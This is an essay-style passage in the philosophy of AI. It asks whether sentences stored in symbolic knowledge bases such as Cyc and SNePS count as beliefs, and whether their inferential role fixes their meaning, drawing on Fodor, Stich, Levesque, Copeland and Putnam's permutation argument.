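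An inner sentence counts as a belief only if it is used in the right way. Someone who wonders whether Fido is a dog and someone who is sure of it would both have a sentence with that content in their heads, but the sentence would play a different role in each. A believed sentence is ready to serve as a premise wherever it is relevant, and to help the person work out how to get what they want. Philosophers say that such a sentence is in the person's "belief box", which is shorthand for this role and not a literal box in the head. Similarly, a program doesn't have beliefs just because a programmer named one of its files "beliefs".

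Fodor based his argument for inner sentences on two features of thought. People can believe indefinitely many things, including things that have never occurred to them before, such as that elephants despise bowling. And anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Both facts are easy to explain if thoughts consist of parts that people can recombine. The Fido system has the same two features. It uses the same three symbols for chases(Fido, Tibbles) and chases(Tibbles, Fido), and an engine that can process one can process the other. Its states therefore have the kind of structure that Fodor thought beliefs must have, though this doesn't show that the system believes anything.

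Other philosophers, including David Lewis, have argued that beliefs are structured more like maps. Maps also have recombinable parts, and they are easier to update. If a cartographer moves a mountain, its distance from everything else on the map changes at once. If somebody replaces the sentence "The peak is 15 km north of the river" with "The peak is 20 km north of the river", no other sentence changes until something works out the consequences. But it is hard to see how a single map could represent inconsistent beliefs, which people do have. Knowledge bases have the strengths and weaknesses of sentences. When an editor corrects one assertion, others that depended on it stay wrong unless a program finds them.

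### The knowledge representation hypothesis

Many AI researchers held a similar view without arguing for it. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, called it the knowledge representation hypothesis. On this hypothesis, any intelligent machine has structural ingredients that meet two conditions:

- Outside observers naturally read these ingredients as statements of what the machine knows.
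- Whatever observers make of them, the ingredients play an essential part in causing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

Smith gives the example of a process that we are inclined to say knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, perhaps because of how it answers questions about where dinosaurs lived or responds to theories about why they died out. If the hypothesis is right, the process has an ingredient that we would read as "Dinosaurs were warm-blooded", and that ingredient leads it to respond as it does.

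A comment in a program's source code, such as "Fido is a dog", meets only the first condition, because the computer ignores it. The chess program brings its queen out early, but none of the causes of this habit reads as a statement that queens should come out early. In the delivery robot, the sentence "The bridge is open" meets both conditions for the robot's answers, but it doesn't affect the driving. The penalty table that controls the driving doesn't read as a statement.

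Cyc is a harder case because a specialised module may produce the answer from an equivalent data structure rather than from the CycL sentence that people read. A defender of the view can reply that an engineer who understood the data structure would read it as the same statement. This seems right, although it makes "naturally read" depend on the reader's training.

The second condition also means that the engine responds only to the form of sentences, as Smith stressed. When an interpreter for the programming language Lisp receives the expression (+ 2 3) and returns 5, nothing in this process depends on the numeral 2 standing for the number two. Likewise, the engine that derives Mammal(Fido) would work just as well if "Dog" were replaced with "G0047" throughout. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for explaining a system's attitude to a sentence than for explaining what the sentence means.

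Smith did not endorse the hypothesis. He distinguished a strong version, that anything that knows must be built this way, from a weak version, that something that knows can be built this way. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one.

The case for beliefs in knowledge bases needs only the weak version. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection to the strong version in which an imaginary alien called Rudolfo becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves just like his neighbours. It seems natural to say Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if he has no inner sentences. If so, sentences aren't necessary for belief, but using them in the right way could still be sufficient.

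### Evidence and action

A system uses a sentence in the right way if the sentence plays the role that functionalists assign to belief, which is to respond to evidence, combine freely with other beliefs and, together with goals, guide action.

People acquire many beliefs by being told things, especially about distant places and the past, so a typed assertion doesn't necessarily fail the requirement about evidence. It matters more whether the system can respond to signs that its informant is wrong. In *Logical Foundations for Belief Representation* (1986), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport gives an example of someone who reasons from another person's beliefs: John believes q, I believe what John believes, p is logically equivalent to q, so I should believe p. A reasoner who catches John in a few mistakes can drop the second premise, and with it the reason for believing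 p. The Fido system has no premises about its informants and accepts whatever anyone enters.

Cyc does somewhat better, since it can give up a statement. According to *CYC*, a 1997 critical review by the philosopher Jack Copeland, Cyc was meant to try to reject one of the underlying premises when it derived two conflicting statements. It chooses using notes about matters such as which premises are least likely to turn out false and which have known exceptions. The people who enter the knowledge also write these notes, so Cyc's revisions depend more on human judgments about the evidence than on evidence Cyc has gathered itself.

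The requirement about action is hard to meet for a system that only answers questions, but answering can involve more than reading out the relevant statement. Rapaport describes programs from the 1970s and 1980s that kept a profile of each user's interests, beliefs and familiarity with the topic. One of them, UC, had to distinguish novices from experts. Suppose such a program stores the assertion novice(Ann) and so gives Ann a longer explanation than it would give an expert. The program has used the assertion to decide how to meet a goal its designers built in, being helpful, without telling anybody that Ann is a novice. This makes it harder to maintain that the program has beliefs only about its own records, since a report on the records would have mentioned the entry about Ann. Similarly, when Cyc handled the request about appendectomies, it used the rule about removing parts to work out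 what the researchers meant by "and", though nobody had asked about the rule.

### States that carry information without being beliefs

The philosopher Stephen Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave the best-known account of what it means for a belief to combine freely with others. The paper is about psychological states that help produce beliefs but are not themselves beliefs, which Stich called subdoxastic, from the Greek for belief.

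One of Stich's examples is an experiment on depth perception by the psychologist Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the visual system must have measured the shift, but the viewers couldn't say why some dots looked closer. In another experiment, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, after enlarging the pupils in one of them. The men rated that photograph as more attractive but generally couldn't identify any difference. Stich thought it was intuitively clear that Julesz's viewers had no belief about the displacement of dots on their retinas. He thought the same about the men and the pupils, though less firmly, because some of them might have noticed the difference if someone had drawn their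 attention to it.

Stich found two differences between beliefs and subdoxastic states. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to support almost any other, given suitable further beliefs, whereas subdoxastic states have only a few specialised inferential connections.

Stich illustrated this with grammar. Suppose that every English speaker's brain stores a certain rule r, which Stich himself doubted, and that a linguist has also come to believe r by studying the language. Suppose too that the linguist and an ordinary speaker both learn that if r is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably infer that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The ordinary speaker won't, although r is in the speaker's head too, because the speaker's copy of the rule helps with understanding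 sentences and judging whether they are grammatical, and does very little else.

An assertion that nobody has ever queried is more like the linguist's belief than the speaker's rule. Suppose that Dog(Fido) has been in the store for ten years without contributing to any answer. Somebody then adds a rule that if Fido is a dog, the tenant of flat 12 owes a pet fee. The engine can now derive that the tenant owes the fee, although whoever entered Dog(Fido) never thought about rent. Stich's criterion concerns potential connections, and the assertion has had these all along. Researchers adopted general representations to allow much the same kind of reuse. Smith recounts that earlier programs were made up of procedures for particular tasks and were hard to make general or modular. A stored statement about the world could serve many tasks.

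The delivery robot's penalty table is more like the speaker's rule. It carries information about the bridge in some sense, but only the route planner can use it. If somebody tells the robot that a closed bridge means the bakery will run out of flour, the robot won't draw any conclusion about the bakery from the table.

Stich also distinguished questions that bring out an existing belief, such as asking a woman for her mother's maiden name, from questions that lead someone to form a new one, such as asking one of Hess's subjects about the pupils. In a system that works backward, the query Dog(Fido) is like the question about the maiden name because it retrieves a stored sentence. The query Mammal(Fido) makes the system form a new sentence, although from other sentences that are themselves candidates for belief.

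A knowledge base can fall short of free combination too. According to Copeland, Cyc's general inference mechanism at the time was guaranteed to find inferences only among Horn clauses. A Horn clause, written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", has at most one alternative that isn't negated. "Fido broke the vase or Tibbles broke the vase" has two, so such a mechanism might fail to conclude that something broke the vase. But Stich allowed that people don't draw every valid inference either, and that some valid inferences may be psychologically impossible for them. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the states behind what people sincerely say meet standards such as inferential integration and sensitivity to evidence only imperfectly. If so, we can't reject a knowledge base merely because it has gaps, and we have to ask how large they are.

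The Fido system also seems to meet only part of the requirement that believers have access to their beliefs. It can assent to "Fido is a dog" when asked. It can't answer "Do you believe that Fido is a dog?", but Stich pointed out that toddlers often can't answer such questions either. He also thought that a normal person has a characteristic conscious experience when attending to a belief, and nothing about an inference engine suggests that it has one. Anyone who considers this experience essential to belief will say that the system's assertions are, at best, subdoxastic states with unusually good inferential connections.

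Calling the program an "inference engine" doesn't settle whether the data it processes are beliefs. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that even retinal stimulation counts as a belief, because the perceiver uses it in inference as one uses beliefs. By that reasoning, every number an engine processes would be a belief. Stich agreed that inference probably extends deep into perception, but concluded that things other than beliefs can take part in it. His conclusion is more useful for software because it preserves the difference between an assertion that any rule can use and a number that only one module can use.

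### Storage without endorsement

A knowledge base usually contains many sentences that nothing in the system treats as true. In Cyc, "Fluorine is a gas" can be true in the microtheory about normal temperatures and false in one about the temperature of liquid nitrogen, at which fluorine is a liquid. These are consistent, since one could write the temperature into each sentence, and Cyc could believe both of the longer sentences. But if experts disagree, and a statement is true in one expert's microtheory and false in another's, Cyc has recorded two opinions and need not hold either. One can't tell from the sentence alone which case applies.

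Wikidata's deprecated statements are a simpler example, since editors keep them in the database while regarding them as wrong.

Truth maintenance systems explicitly distinguish storing a statement from accepting it. In the system that Jon Doyle described in 1979, each statement has a label, IN or OUT. A statement is IN if the system currently has a valid reason for it, and OUT if it has none. An OUT statement stays in memory and can become IN again if a reason for it returns. A statement's negation has its own label, so OUT doesn't mean false. If "Fido is ill" and "Fido is not ill" are both OUT, the system accepts neither. Smith reported that in Doyle's systems the records of these reasons play a causal role in inference.

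SNePS, the Semantic Network Processing System, applies the same idea to a network. Stuart Shapiro and his colleagues developed it at the State University of New York at Buffalo. Its nodes stand for things an agent thinks about, including propositions. The system marks the propositions it treats as true as asserted. It also needs unasserted propositions to represent, for example, that John believes that Lucy is rich. The proposition that John believes this is asserted, but the proposition that Lucy is rich may not be.

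The system can't freely combine propositions inside belief reports with the rest of its network. Rapaport, who worked with the SNePS group, imagines that John has just become editor of the journal *Cognitive Science* but hasn't been told. John believes that the editor is rich and that he himself is not. The system knows that John is the editor. If it substituted "John" for "the editor" inside the report, it would wrongly conclude that John believes he himself is rich.

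The SNePS researchers used the network, together with a component for acting, to implement the minds of agents, often named Cassie. Rapaport wrote that a database of information about people and their beliefs "constitutes the beliefs of the system" about them. He preferred the term "belief representation" to "knowledge representation" because such a database may contain falsehoods, and nobody can know something false. He wasn't entirely consistent about how literally he attributed beliefs to the system. Elsewhere in the same article he put the system's "beliefs" in quotation marks, and he wrote of AI systems that would simulate a mind "or perhaps be" one.

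The way SNePS works supports the claim better than the choice of words does. It combines asserted propositions to infer new ones. If somebody withdraws a proposition, the belief revision component also removes the assertion mark from anything that has lost its support. Designers can also write policies that make the agent act when it comes to "believe" a certain proposition, meaning that the proposition becomes asserted. For instance, Cassie could have a policy of stepping aside when "Fido is running toward me" becomes asserted. The proposition would then help to cause an action as well as further inferences.

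Besides triggering an action through the policy, the sentence could let Cassie conclude that Fido is not asleep, or that Tibbles is safe for the moment. A thermostat's state has no such uses. If the sentence only triggered the action, a sceptic could fairly call the policy a thermostat's switch with a sentence attached. The assertion mark is just another item in memory, and it is evidence of belief only because the programs for inference, revision and action treat marked and unmarked propositions differently.

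### Explicit and implicit belief

If accepted sentences are beliefs, are their consequences beliefs too? In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), the computer scientist Hector Levesque complained that nobody had adequately described the kind of belief that terms such as "knowledge base" assume. In the leading formal account, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had begun, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. An agent that believes Fido is a dog and all dogs are mammals therefore also believes Fido is a mammal, because he is one in every world where both premises are true. The same holds for every other consequence of its beliefs, however long the derivation.

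Even the tiny Fido store would have infinitely many beliefs on this account. Its five assertions yield only two new simple facts, Mammal(Fido) and Mammal(Tibbles). But they also yield:

- ¬¬Dog(Fido), ¬¬¬¬Dog(Fido), and so on, with any even number of negations;
- Dog(Fido) ∨ Cat(Fido), Dog(Fido) ∨ chases(Tibbles, Fido), and every other sentence that joins Dog(Fido) to something else with "or";
- every truth of logic, such as that Fido either chases himself or doesn't.

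No computer could store all of these. Levesque therefore distinguished a relatively small set of explicit beliefs from an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes the logical consequences of the explicit beliefs. His logic has a separate operator for each kind. For explicit belief, he replaced possible worlds with situations, which can support both a sentence and its negation, or neither.

In the Fido example, an incoherent situation can support both Dog(Fido) and ¬Dog(Fido) but leave Mammal(Fido) unsettled. It also supports "If Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal", because logicians treat this as "Either Fido is not a dog or he is a mammal", and the situation supports the first alternative. The situation therefore supports both premises but not the conclusion, so an agent can explicitly believe the premises without explicitly believing that Fido is a mammal, although it does believe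 this implicitly.

Explicit beliefs in this sense still don't correspond exactly to the sentences in a file. Any situation that supports Dog(Fido) also supports Dog(Fido) ∨ Cat(Fido), so an agent that explicitly believes the first sentence also explicitly believes the second, and infinitely many others for the same reason. One could say that some of these, such as ¬¬Dog(Fido), are the same belief in different notation, but this is less plausible for a sentence that also mentions cats.

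Someone who thinks that beliefs are stored sentences would do best to count only explicit beliefs as beliefs, and to treat implicit beliefs as what the explicit ones commit the system to. But for predicting what a real system will do, the most useful set is the sentences its inference engine can derive in the time available. This set is larger than the set of stored sentences and smaller than the set of all their consequences, and a faster processor would enlarge it even if the stored sentences stayed the same.

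### Copeland on contradictions in Cyc

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one person enters "Fido is a dog" and another enters "Fido is not a dog". The first sentence implies that either Fido is a dog or the world ended ten minutes ago. Together with the second sentence, this implies that the world ended ten minutes ago. Copeland used a two-step derivation like this one to show how little reasoning is needed, and added that it takes only three steps if the engine is restricted to Horn clauses.

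Copeland argued that Cyc's methods for choosing between conflicting conclusions were too weak to prevent this. When Cyc can't tell which premise to reject, it compares the two lines of inference by several criteria. One favours the shorter inference, but he saw no general reason why shorter inferences should be more likely to reach true conclusions, and his own derivation is very short. Another favours the inference with the stronger "causal flavour".

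The causal criterion was meant for puzzles such as the Yale shooting problem. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. The system assumes that loaded guns normally stay loaded and that living people normally stay alive. The first assumption implies that Freda dies, while the second implies that the gun somehow became unloaded. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc with Lenat, proposed choosing the story with the fewest changes left unexplained by known causal rules. Cyc has a rule that shooting people causes death, so it should conclude that Freda is dead. Copeland replied that this works only if Cyc lacks the rule that removing a gun's bullets unloads it. With that rule, Cyc has a known cause for the change in each story, so the criterion no longer favours either. The example is damaging because the extra rule is true and is the kind of common sense that Cyc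 was built to contain.

If the conflict remained, Copeland thought Cyc could shut down and wait for a person, set aside every assertion involved, which might be a great many, or carry on at the risk of the damage spreading. Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum seemed to recommend carrying on. They compared a large knowledge base to a set of buttes, steep hills that stand apart, so a local tremor needn't bring them all down. Copeland objected that Cyc was a single integrated system. If one part could use another's conclusions, as its designers wanted, an inconsistency could also spread between them. The affected part would answer yes to anything, and he thought it would be dangerous to keep such a system running if, for instance, it controlled missiles.

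This would also undermine the case for belief. If a system answered yes to every question, its answers would no longer depend on which sentences people had stored, so the stored sentences would no longer play the role of beliefs.

Cyc's microtheories provide a partial reply. Since Cyc keeps them separate, contradictions between them needn't spread. This separation doesn't help when two people enter contradictory sentences in the same microtheory, or when a contradiction emerges only after a long derivation. Cyc then has to weigh the arguments on each side, and Copeland's complaints about the criteria would apply to any that it still uses.

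Another option is to change the logic. SNePS uses one in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and when its revision component detects an explicit contradiction, it prompts the user to choose which underlying assumption to withdraw. Copeland acknowledged that such logics exist but warned that they tend to lose other useful principles too. One principle commonly lost is the inference from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, which people use whenever they find something by elimination.

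An engine can also avoid the problem by making fewer kinds of inference. The simple engine that derived Mammal(Fido) looks for rules whose "then" part matches the query. If it were asked whether the world ended ten minutes ago, it would find no such rule and stop, even if the store contained both "Fido is a dog" and "Fido is not a dog." It never builds the "or" sentence that Copeland's derivation needs. It would also miss many sound conclusions, and it might answer yes to both "Is Fido a dog?" and "Is Fido not a dog?" People have inconsistent beliefs too, but someone who noticed that they had given both answers would normally take one back.

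## The view that a statement's meaning is its place in a web of inference

If the delivery robot believes that the bridge is open, the sentence in its memory must mean something about the bridge. Nothing discussed so far explains how it could, because McCarthy lets the observer choose the sentence, and an inference engine responds only to a sentence's form.

Inferential-role theories explain the meaning of a sentence by the inferences that connect it to other sentences. On this view, one could explain what Dog means in the five assertions about Fido and Tibbles by listing the inferences the engine can make with it. For any x, the engine can derive Mammal(x) from Dog(x), but not Dog(x) from Mammal(x). On the purest version of the theory, a complete list of these inferences would give the symbol's meaning without mentioning any animals.

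### What counts as an inferential role

Words such as "and" make this view attractive. People who understand "and" infer both P and Q from "P and Q", and infer "P and Q" from P together with Q. There seems to be nothing more to know about the word, and it names no object.

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars extended the idea to descriptive words in the 1950s. He argued that saying the German word "rot" means red is saying that "rot" does the same job in German as "red" does in English. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002), explains that Sellars compared a language to a game. A player can move from an observation to a sentence, as when someone sees Fido and thinks "That's a dog". Players can also move from one sentence to another, or from a sentence to an action. Sellars also allowed "free" positions, which are sentences that a player accepts without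 having observed or inferred them. Apart from receiving and displaying text, the Fido system has only free positions and moves between sentences.

Later philosophers disagreed about whether a role extends beyond the head. Gilbert Harman held that the content of a thought depends on its role in a person's psychology, and that calculation is a more fundamental use of symbols than communication. But he counted relations to things in the world as part of the role. Ned Block limited the role to what happens inside the head and added a separate factor to account for what thoughts refer to.

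Robert Brandom's version is the closest to knowledge engineering. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, summarises it as the view that a sentence's meaning is what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. Many of these connections don't depend on logical form. "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is a good inference because of what the words mean, and changing "wet" to "dry" makes it a bad one. Brandom regards "if ... then" as a tool for stating such inferences explicitly. Rule 3 explicitly states the inference that English speakers already make from "dog" to "mammal".

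By Brandom's standard, the symbol Dog has only a small part of the meaning of the English word "dog". The five assertions don't make Dog incompatible with Cat, and they leave out many inferences that an ordinary speaker makes from "dog", about barking, vets and muddy carpets.

### Rapaport's claim that relations among symbols are enough

Rapaport holds, against Searle's Chinese room argument, that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding if there are enough symbols and they are connected in the right way.

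People usually think of semantics as a relation between symbols and the things they stand for. Rapaport places both sides of this relation inside the system. When Cassie, the SNePS agent, hears that something is round, she links the word "round" to a node for the concept of roundness. If she also sees a round object, her visual system produces a node for it, and she can then connect the word with the object by connecting two nodes. The object may have caused its node, but Cassie can't compare the node with the object itself, because looking again would only give her another node.

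Rapaport also argues from a regress. People often understand something new by matching it to something familiar, as when a beginner learns French words through their English equivalents. They must also understand the familiar thing, perhaps by matching it to a third. This chain must end somewhere, and he thinks it ends with a system of symbols that a thinker understands simply by being used to working with it.

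On this account, meaning comes in degrees. If Cassie learns that round things have curved surfaces, "round" comes to mean more to her. Stich argued that someone with a single isolated "belief" doesn't have any beliefs. Rapaport would call it a belief, but one that means very little. He compares this person to a patient who carries a message from a doctor to a dentist. The doctor and dentist understand the message because they can link it to other things they know, but the patient can't.

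David Lewis had objected to theories of this kind that translating a sentence does not give its meaning. Somebody could learn to translate every English sentence into an artificial language of semantic labels, which Lewis called Markerese, without knowing the conditions under which any of the sentences would be true. Rapaport answers that a thinker can only ever translate, and that Cassie needs belief conditions rather than truth conditions. For example, she should believe "Lucy pets a dog" if she believes that one node represents someone named Lucy, that another represents a dog, and that the first pets the second.

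This is a plausible account of how Cassie uses the sentence, but it doesn't explain how she could be wrong. Suppose Fido is a wolf whose owner has lied to everyone. Dog(Fido) is then false, even though it fits with everything else in the store. Rapaport doesn't deny that truth exists, but he says it is unavailable to the thinker and so plays no part in explaining how the thinker understands. But someone who wants to know how a stored statement describes the world is asking about the relation he sets aside.

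### Renaming the symbols

A large hand-built knowledge base looks like the best case for an inferential-role theory, because its builders have written down millions of connections that one can inspect. With people, philosophers have to guess at these connections from what people say and do.

The English names in such a store can make its web look richer than it is. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott criticised programmers for giving programs and data structures names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He advised a researcher with a main loop called UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034, then see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has since used for a common fallacy about AI, according to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023).

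After renaming, the Fido store becomes:

1. G1(a)
2. G2(b)
3. ∀x (G1(x) → G3(x))
4. ∀x (G2(x) → G3(x))
5. G4(a, b)

Nobody could tell from these five lines that they are about dogs and cats. They might equally well record that a is a borrower, b is a bank, all borrowers and banks are legal persons, and a owes money to b. Without line 5, one couldn't tell G1 from G2, because swapping them, along with a and b, would produce the same four lines in a different order. So if a term's meaning were only its place in the web, Dog and Cat would have meant the same thing until someone added the statement that Fido chases Tibbles.

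Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum accepted the challenge for Cyc. In a 1991 passage that Rapaport quotes, they say that the problem of "genuine semantics" gets easier as a knowledge base grows. They say one could rename all of Cyc's terms G001, G002 and so on, then work out what each original name must have been "using our knowledge of the world". Rapaport compares this to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example of a railway map without place names. Someone could still describe each station by its connections to the others, for instance as the only one where eight lines meet.

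Lenat and Feigenbaum were probably right that people could recover many of the names. But they would do it by matching the pattern in the store to a pattern they already know, so the experiment depends on the human reader's knowledge. It is good evidence that Cyc's web has a distinctive shape, but it does not show whether the shape alone could make G001 stand for dogs. Mathematics gives a fairly clear answer to that question.

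### Dogs as odd numbers

The five assertions can be read as statements about numbers instead of animals. Fido stands for 3, Tibbles for 4, Dog for the odd numbers, Cat for the even numbers, Mammal for the integers and chases for "is less than". All five are then true, since 3 is odd, 4 is even, odd and even numbers are integers, and 3 is less than 4.

Now suppose somebody adds that some chasing is mutual:

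∃x ∃y (chases(x, y) ∧ chases(y, x)).

This reading fails because no two numbers are each less than the other. That is encouraging for the theory, because adding one more sentence about chasing to the store ruled out an unwanted interpretation. The reading can be repaired by letting "chases" mean "is a different number from", but further sentences might rule that out too.

Some readings survive every further sentence. Start with the intended interpretation, on which the symbols stand for the animals and relations that their English names suggest. Then swap the two animals throughout:

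- The name Fido stands for the cat, and the name Tibbles stands for the dog.
- Dog stands for a set that contains this cat and every dog except the real Fido.
- Cat stands for a set that contains the real Fido and every cat except the real Tibbles.
- Mammal stands for the mammals, as before.
- chases holds between two animals if chasing holds between them once the real Fido and the real Tibbles have changed places.

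Dog(Fido) is true on this reading because the cat belongs to the set that Dog now stands for. The rules are true because everything in the two new sets is a mammal. The statement chases(Fido, Tibbles) is also true. It is now about the cat and the dog, in that order; swapping them gives the dog and the cat, and the dog does chase the cat. If any two animals chase each other, the corresponding pair on the new reading do too, so the sentence about mutual chasing doesn't rule this reading out. Adding "No dog is a cat" doesn't rule it out either, since the new sets have no members in common. If somebody adds "Fido barks", we can keep that true by putting the cat in place of the dog in the set for Barks.

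The general result is as follows. Let D be the set of objects in an interpretation I, and let π be any permutation of D, which means a function that sends each object to an object in D, never sends two to the same one, and leaves none out. Define a new interpretation J:

- J(n) = π(I(n)) for each name n.
- J(P) = {π(a) : a ∈ I(P)} for each one-place predicate P.
- J(R) = {⟨π(a), π(b)⟩ : ⟨a, b⟩ ∈ I(R)} for each two-place predicate R.

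Then the same sentences are true under J as under I. For simple sentences this follows from the definitions, since I(n) is in I(P) exactly when π(I(n)) is in J(P). "Not", "and", "or" and "if" preserve the agreement because the truth of a compound depends only on the truth of its parts. "Every" and "some" preserve it because π only rearranges D, so the quantifiers still range over the same objects. Sentences of any length consist of these pieces. A store that names ten different individuals therefore has 10!, or 3,628,800, readings that make the same sentences of its language true.

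The objects don't have to come from D, either. If each animal is assigned a different number, Dog can stand for the numbers assigned to dogs. Every further truth about the animals is also true under this reading, so adding "some chasing is mutual" ruled out "less than" but not numbers.

### Putnam

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the permutation argument famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He showed how to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet every sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. The swap of Fido and Tibbles can be applied across possible situations in the same way. Dog(Fido) would then be true in exactly the situations where the real Fido is a dog, even though the name stands for a cat. So knowing when each whole sentence would be true still wouldn't settle which animal each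 name stands for.

If we keep the numbered reading's sets of numbers fixed, Dog(Fido) means that a certain number is in a certain set, which would remain true even if Fido turned out to be a wolf. A web of inference is compatible with this reading too, so the web doesn't determine what would make its sentences true.

Putnam argued that adding a sentence about reference to the store, such as "The symbol Dog refers to the animals that caused people to use it", is just adding more theory, because a permuted reading can reinterpret the symbols "refers" and "caused" along with the rest. In the best-known answer, Lewis held that some classes are more natural than others, so the class of dogs is a better candidate for the meaning of a word than the class of all dogs except Fido, plus one cat. This seems right as a description of how people interpret each other. But the preference for natural classes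 isn't part of the web, so anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that inferential relations are enough to fix meaning. Philosophers who require real causal contact with dogs, rather than a sentence about it, have also given up that claim.

A defender of inferential roles can respond that every inference in the store stays the same when we swap Fido and Tibbles, so if meaning is inferential role, the meanings haven't changed. On this view, the argument shows only that role doesn't determine reference. Rapaport would accept that, and Block's second factor supplies the reference. The response is consistent, but it gives up content in the sense that matters when someone asks whether a stored statement is true of Fido.

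### Hayes on density

In his "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978 and later papers, the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed to write down in logic what ordinary people know about the physical world. He thought that each symbol's meaning depended on the whole formal theory. He also thought the theory should be dense, with many facts for each concept, so that fewer interpretations would fit it.

Because density is a ratio, a store can grow enormously without becoming any denser. Adding "Fido has a collar", which uses a new symbol, leaves the original reading in numbers intact, because the new symbol can stand for any set that includes 3. The sentence about mutual chasing, which contains no new symbol, ruled out "less than" at once.

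The published figures for Cyc give about 10 assertions per term in 1994 and about 16 in 2017. One shouldn't read too much into these figures, because "Fido is a dog and Tibbles is a cat" can be one assertion or two, depending on who enters it, and an average can hide many terms about which little is stated except their class.

Density rules out readings with the wrong structure and breaks symmetries like the one between G1 and G2. It also gives designers a useful test. If a strange reading fits all the axioms, they can ask what they forgot to write down. But density can't distinguish between readings with the same structure, which include all the permuted ones. If there are infinitely many objects, sentences in ordinary first-order logic can't even fix the structure completely, because they will also have readings with a different infinite number of objects. So Hayes's answer handles the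 "less than" case and makes the cryptogram easier to solve, but it doesn't resolve the case of the cat called Fido.

### The Cyc team's change of engine

Anyone who identifies meaning with inferential role also has to decide whether the inferences that count are the ones the engine actually makes or the ones it ought to make.

Ramanathan Guha and Lenat's 1990 midterm report on Cyc describes how, in the project's early years, what an assertion meant depended on what the inference engine did with it. When the team changed the engine, they had to rewrite assertions. They then looked for a semantics that didn't depend on the engine.

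For example, suppose the first engine treats every rule as a default, so a rule that dogs have four legs causes no trouble when somebody enters a dog with three. A new engine treats every rule as exceptionless and reports a contradiction, so somebody has to change the rule to "Dogs normally have four legs".

If the engine's actual inferences fixed the meaning, the old rule's meaning would have changed with the new engine. But the person who rewrites the rule evidently wants to preserve the claim about dogs that it was meant to express. In some cases they may only want to preserve useful behaviour, but that doesn't explain why people call some of an engine's inferences mistakes. An engine with a bug might derive Dog(Tibbles) from Mammal(Tibbles) and rule 3. If actual inferences fixed meaning, this engine would be reasoning correctly with a symbol → that means "if and only if".

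The standard of correct inference is therefore a more plausible source of meaning than the engine. This fits Brandom's theory, in which the inferences that matter are the ones people hold each other to. But the standard seems to come from the designers rather than from the store, which is a problem for a theory about knowledge bases. Putnam's argument also still applies. A semantics that is independent of the engine specifies how the truth of complex sentences depends on what their symbols stand for, and the permuted readings satisfy that specification.

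### A knowledge base made from arguments

Elenchus, the system Allen describes, uses Brandom's theory as a method for building knowledge bases. Allen treats a knowledge base as a record of what an expert has stated and defended in a dialogue, including which statements the expert thinks follow from which. He rejects the idea that experts have formal structures in their heads that engineers only need to copy.

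The expert's position consists of commitments, which they assert, and denials. A language model acts as the opponent and looks for "tensions", combinations that it claims nobody can coherently maintain. Suppose an expert asserts "Fido is a dog" and denies "Fido is a mammal". The model proposes a tension, which Allen would write as

Dog(Fido) |~ Mammal(Fido).

This means that asserting what is on the left while denying what is on the right is incoherent. The system records the implication if the expert accepts the tension by withdrawing or refining one of the statements, but not if the expert contests it. Incompatibility works the same way, except that nothing is on the right, so Dog(Fido), Cat(Fido) |~ means that one can't assert both. The model's false alarms only waste time, since nothing enters the record without the expert's agreement.

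Allen tried this on PROV-O, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium for recording where data came from. From a 350-word section, the model extracted ten commitments, such as that an entity is a thing with fixed aspects, and then generated seven challenges about points the text left open. The expert, who had co-edited the PROV specifications, withdrew one commitment after recalling that another document had extended the vocabulary. The dialogue ended with 19 commitments, no denials and nine implications. Six of the seven challenges matched design issues that other researchers had reconstructed in a retrospective study of PROV, using 8,820 emails, 666 issues and 152 teleconferences.

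An automated reasoner then checked the record and found that implications don't always chain together. The definition of an entity implies that what counts as one entity depends on context, which in turn implies that PROV-O's expanded terms add expressive power. But the definition doesn't imply that the expanded terms add expressive power. Allen connects this with the designers' decision to keep a small core separate from the extensions. The reasoner also found no implications between the resolutions of different challenges in any of the 34 pairs it tested.

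The match with the six design issues is more impressive than the reasoner's findings, which follow almost automatically from how Elenchus builds the record. Between simple statements, an implication holds only if the expert accepted it or if the same statement appears on both sides. A finding that one statement doesn't imply another may therefore mean only that nobody raised the question. The reasoner here resembles a system that makes the closed world assumption. Allen calls the study illustrative, and acknowledges that the model may miss tensions and that a test with this expert couldn't show whether the method discovers anything new. The version he tested also can't state generalisations such as "Every dog is a mammal", though he describes an experimental extension for class hierarchies.

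The record also has far too few inferential connections to give its statements their meanings. Five of the 19 commitments each imply exactly one other statement and have no further connections. One of these is that activities occur over time, and another is that agents bear responsibility. Swapping these two, along with the statements they imply, would leave the pattern of implications unchanged. Three more commitments have no connections except that each implies itself. Readers can still tell these statements apart because they are in English.

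### Whether every edit changes every meaning

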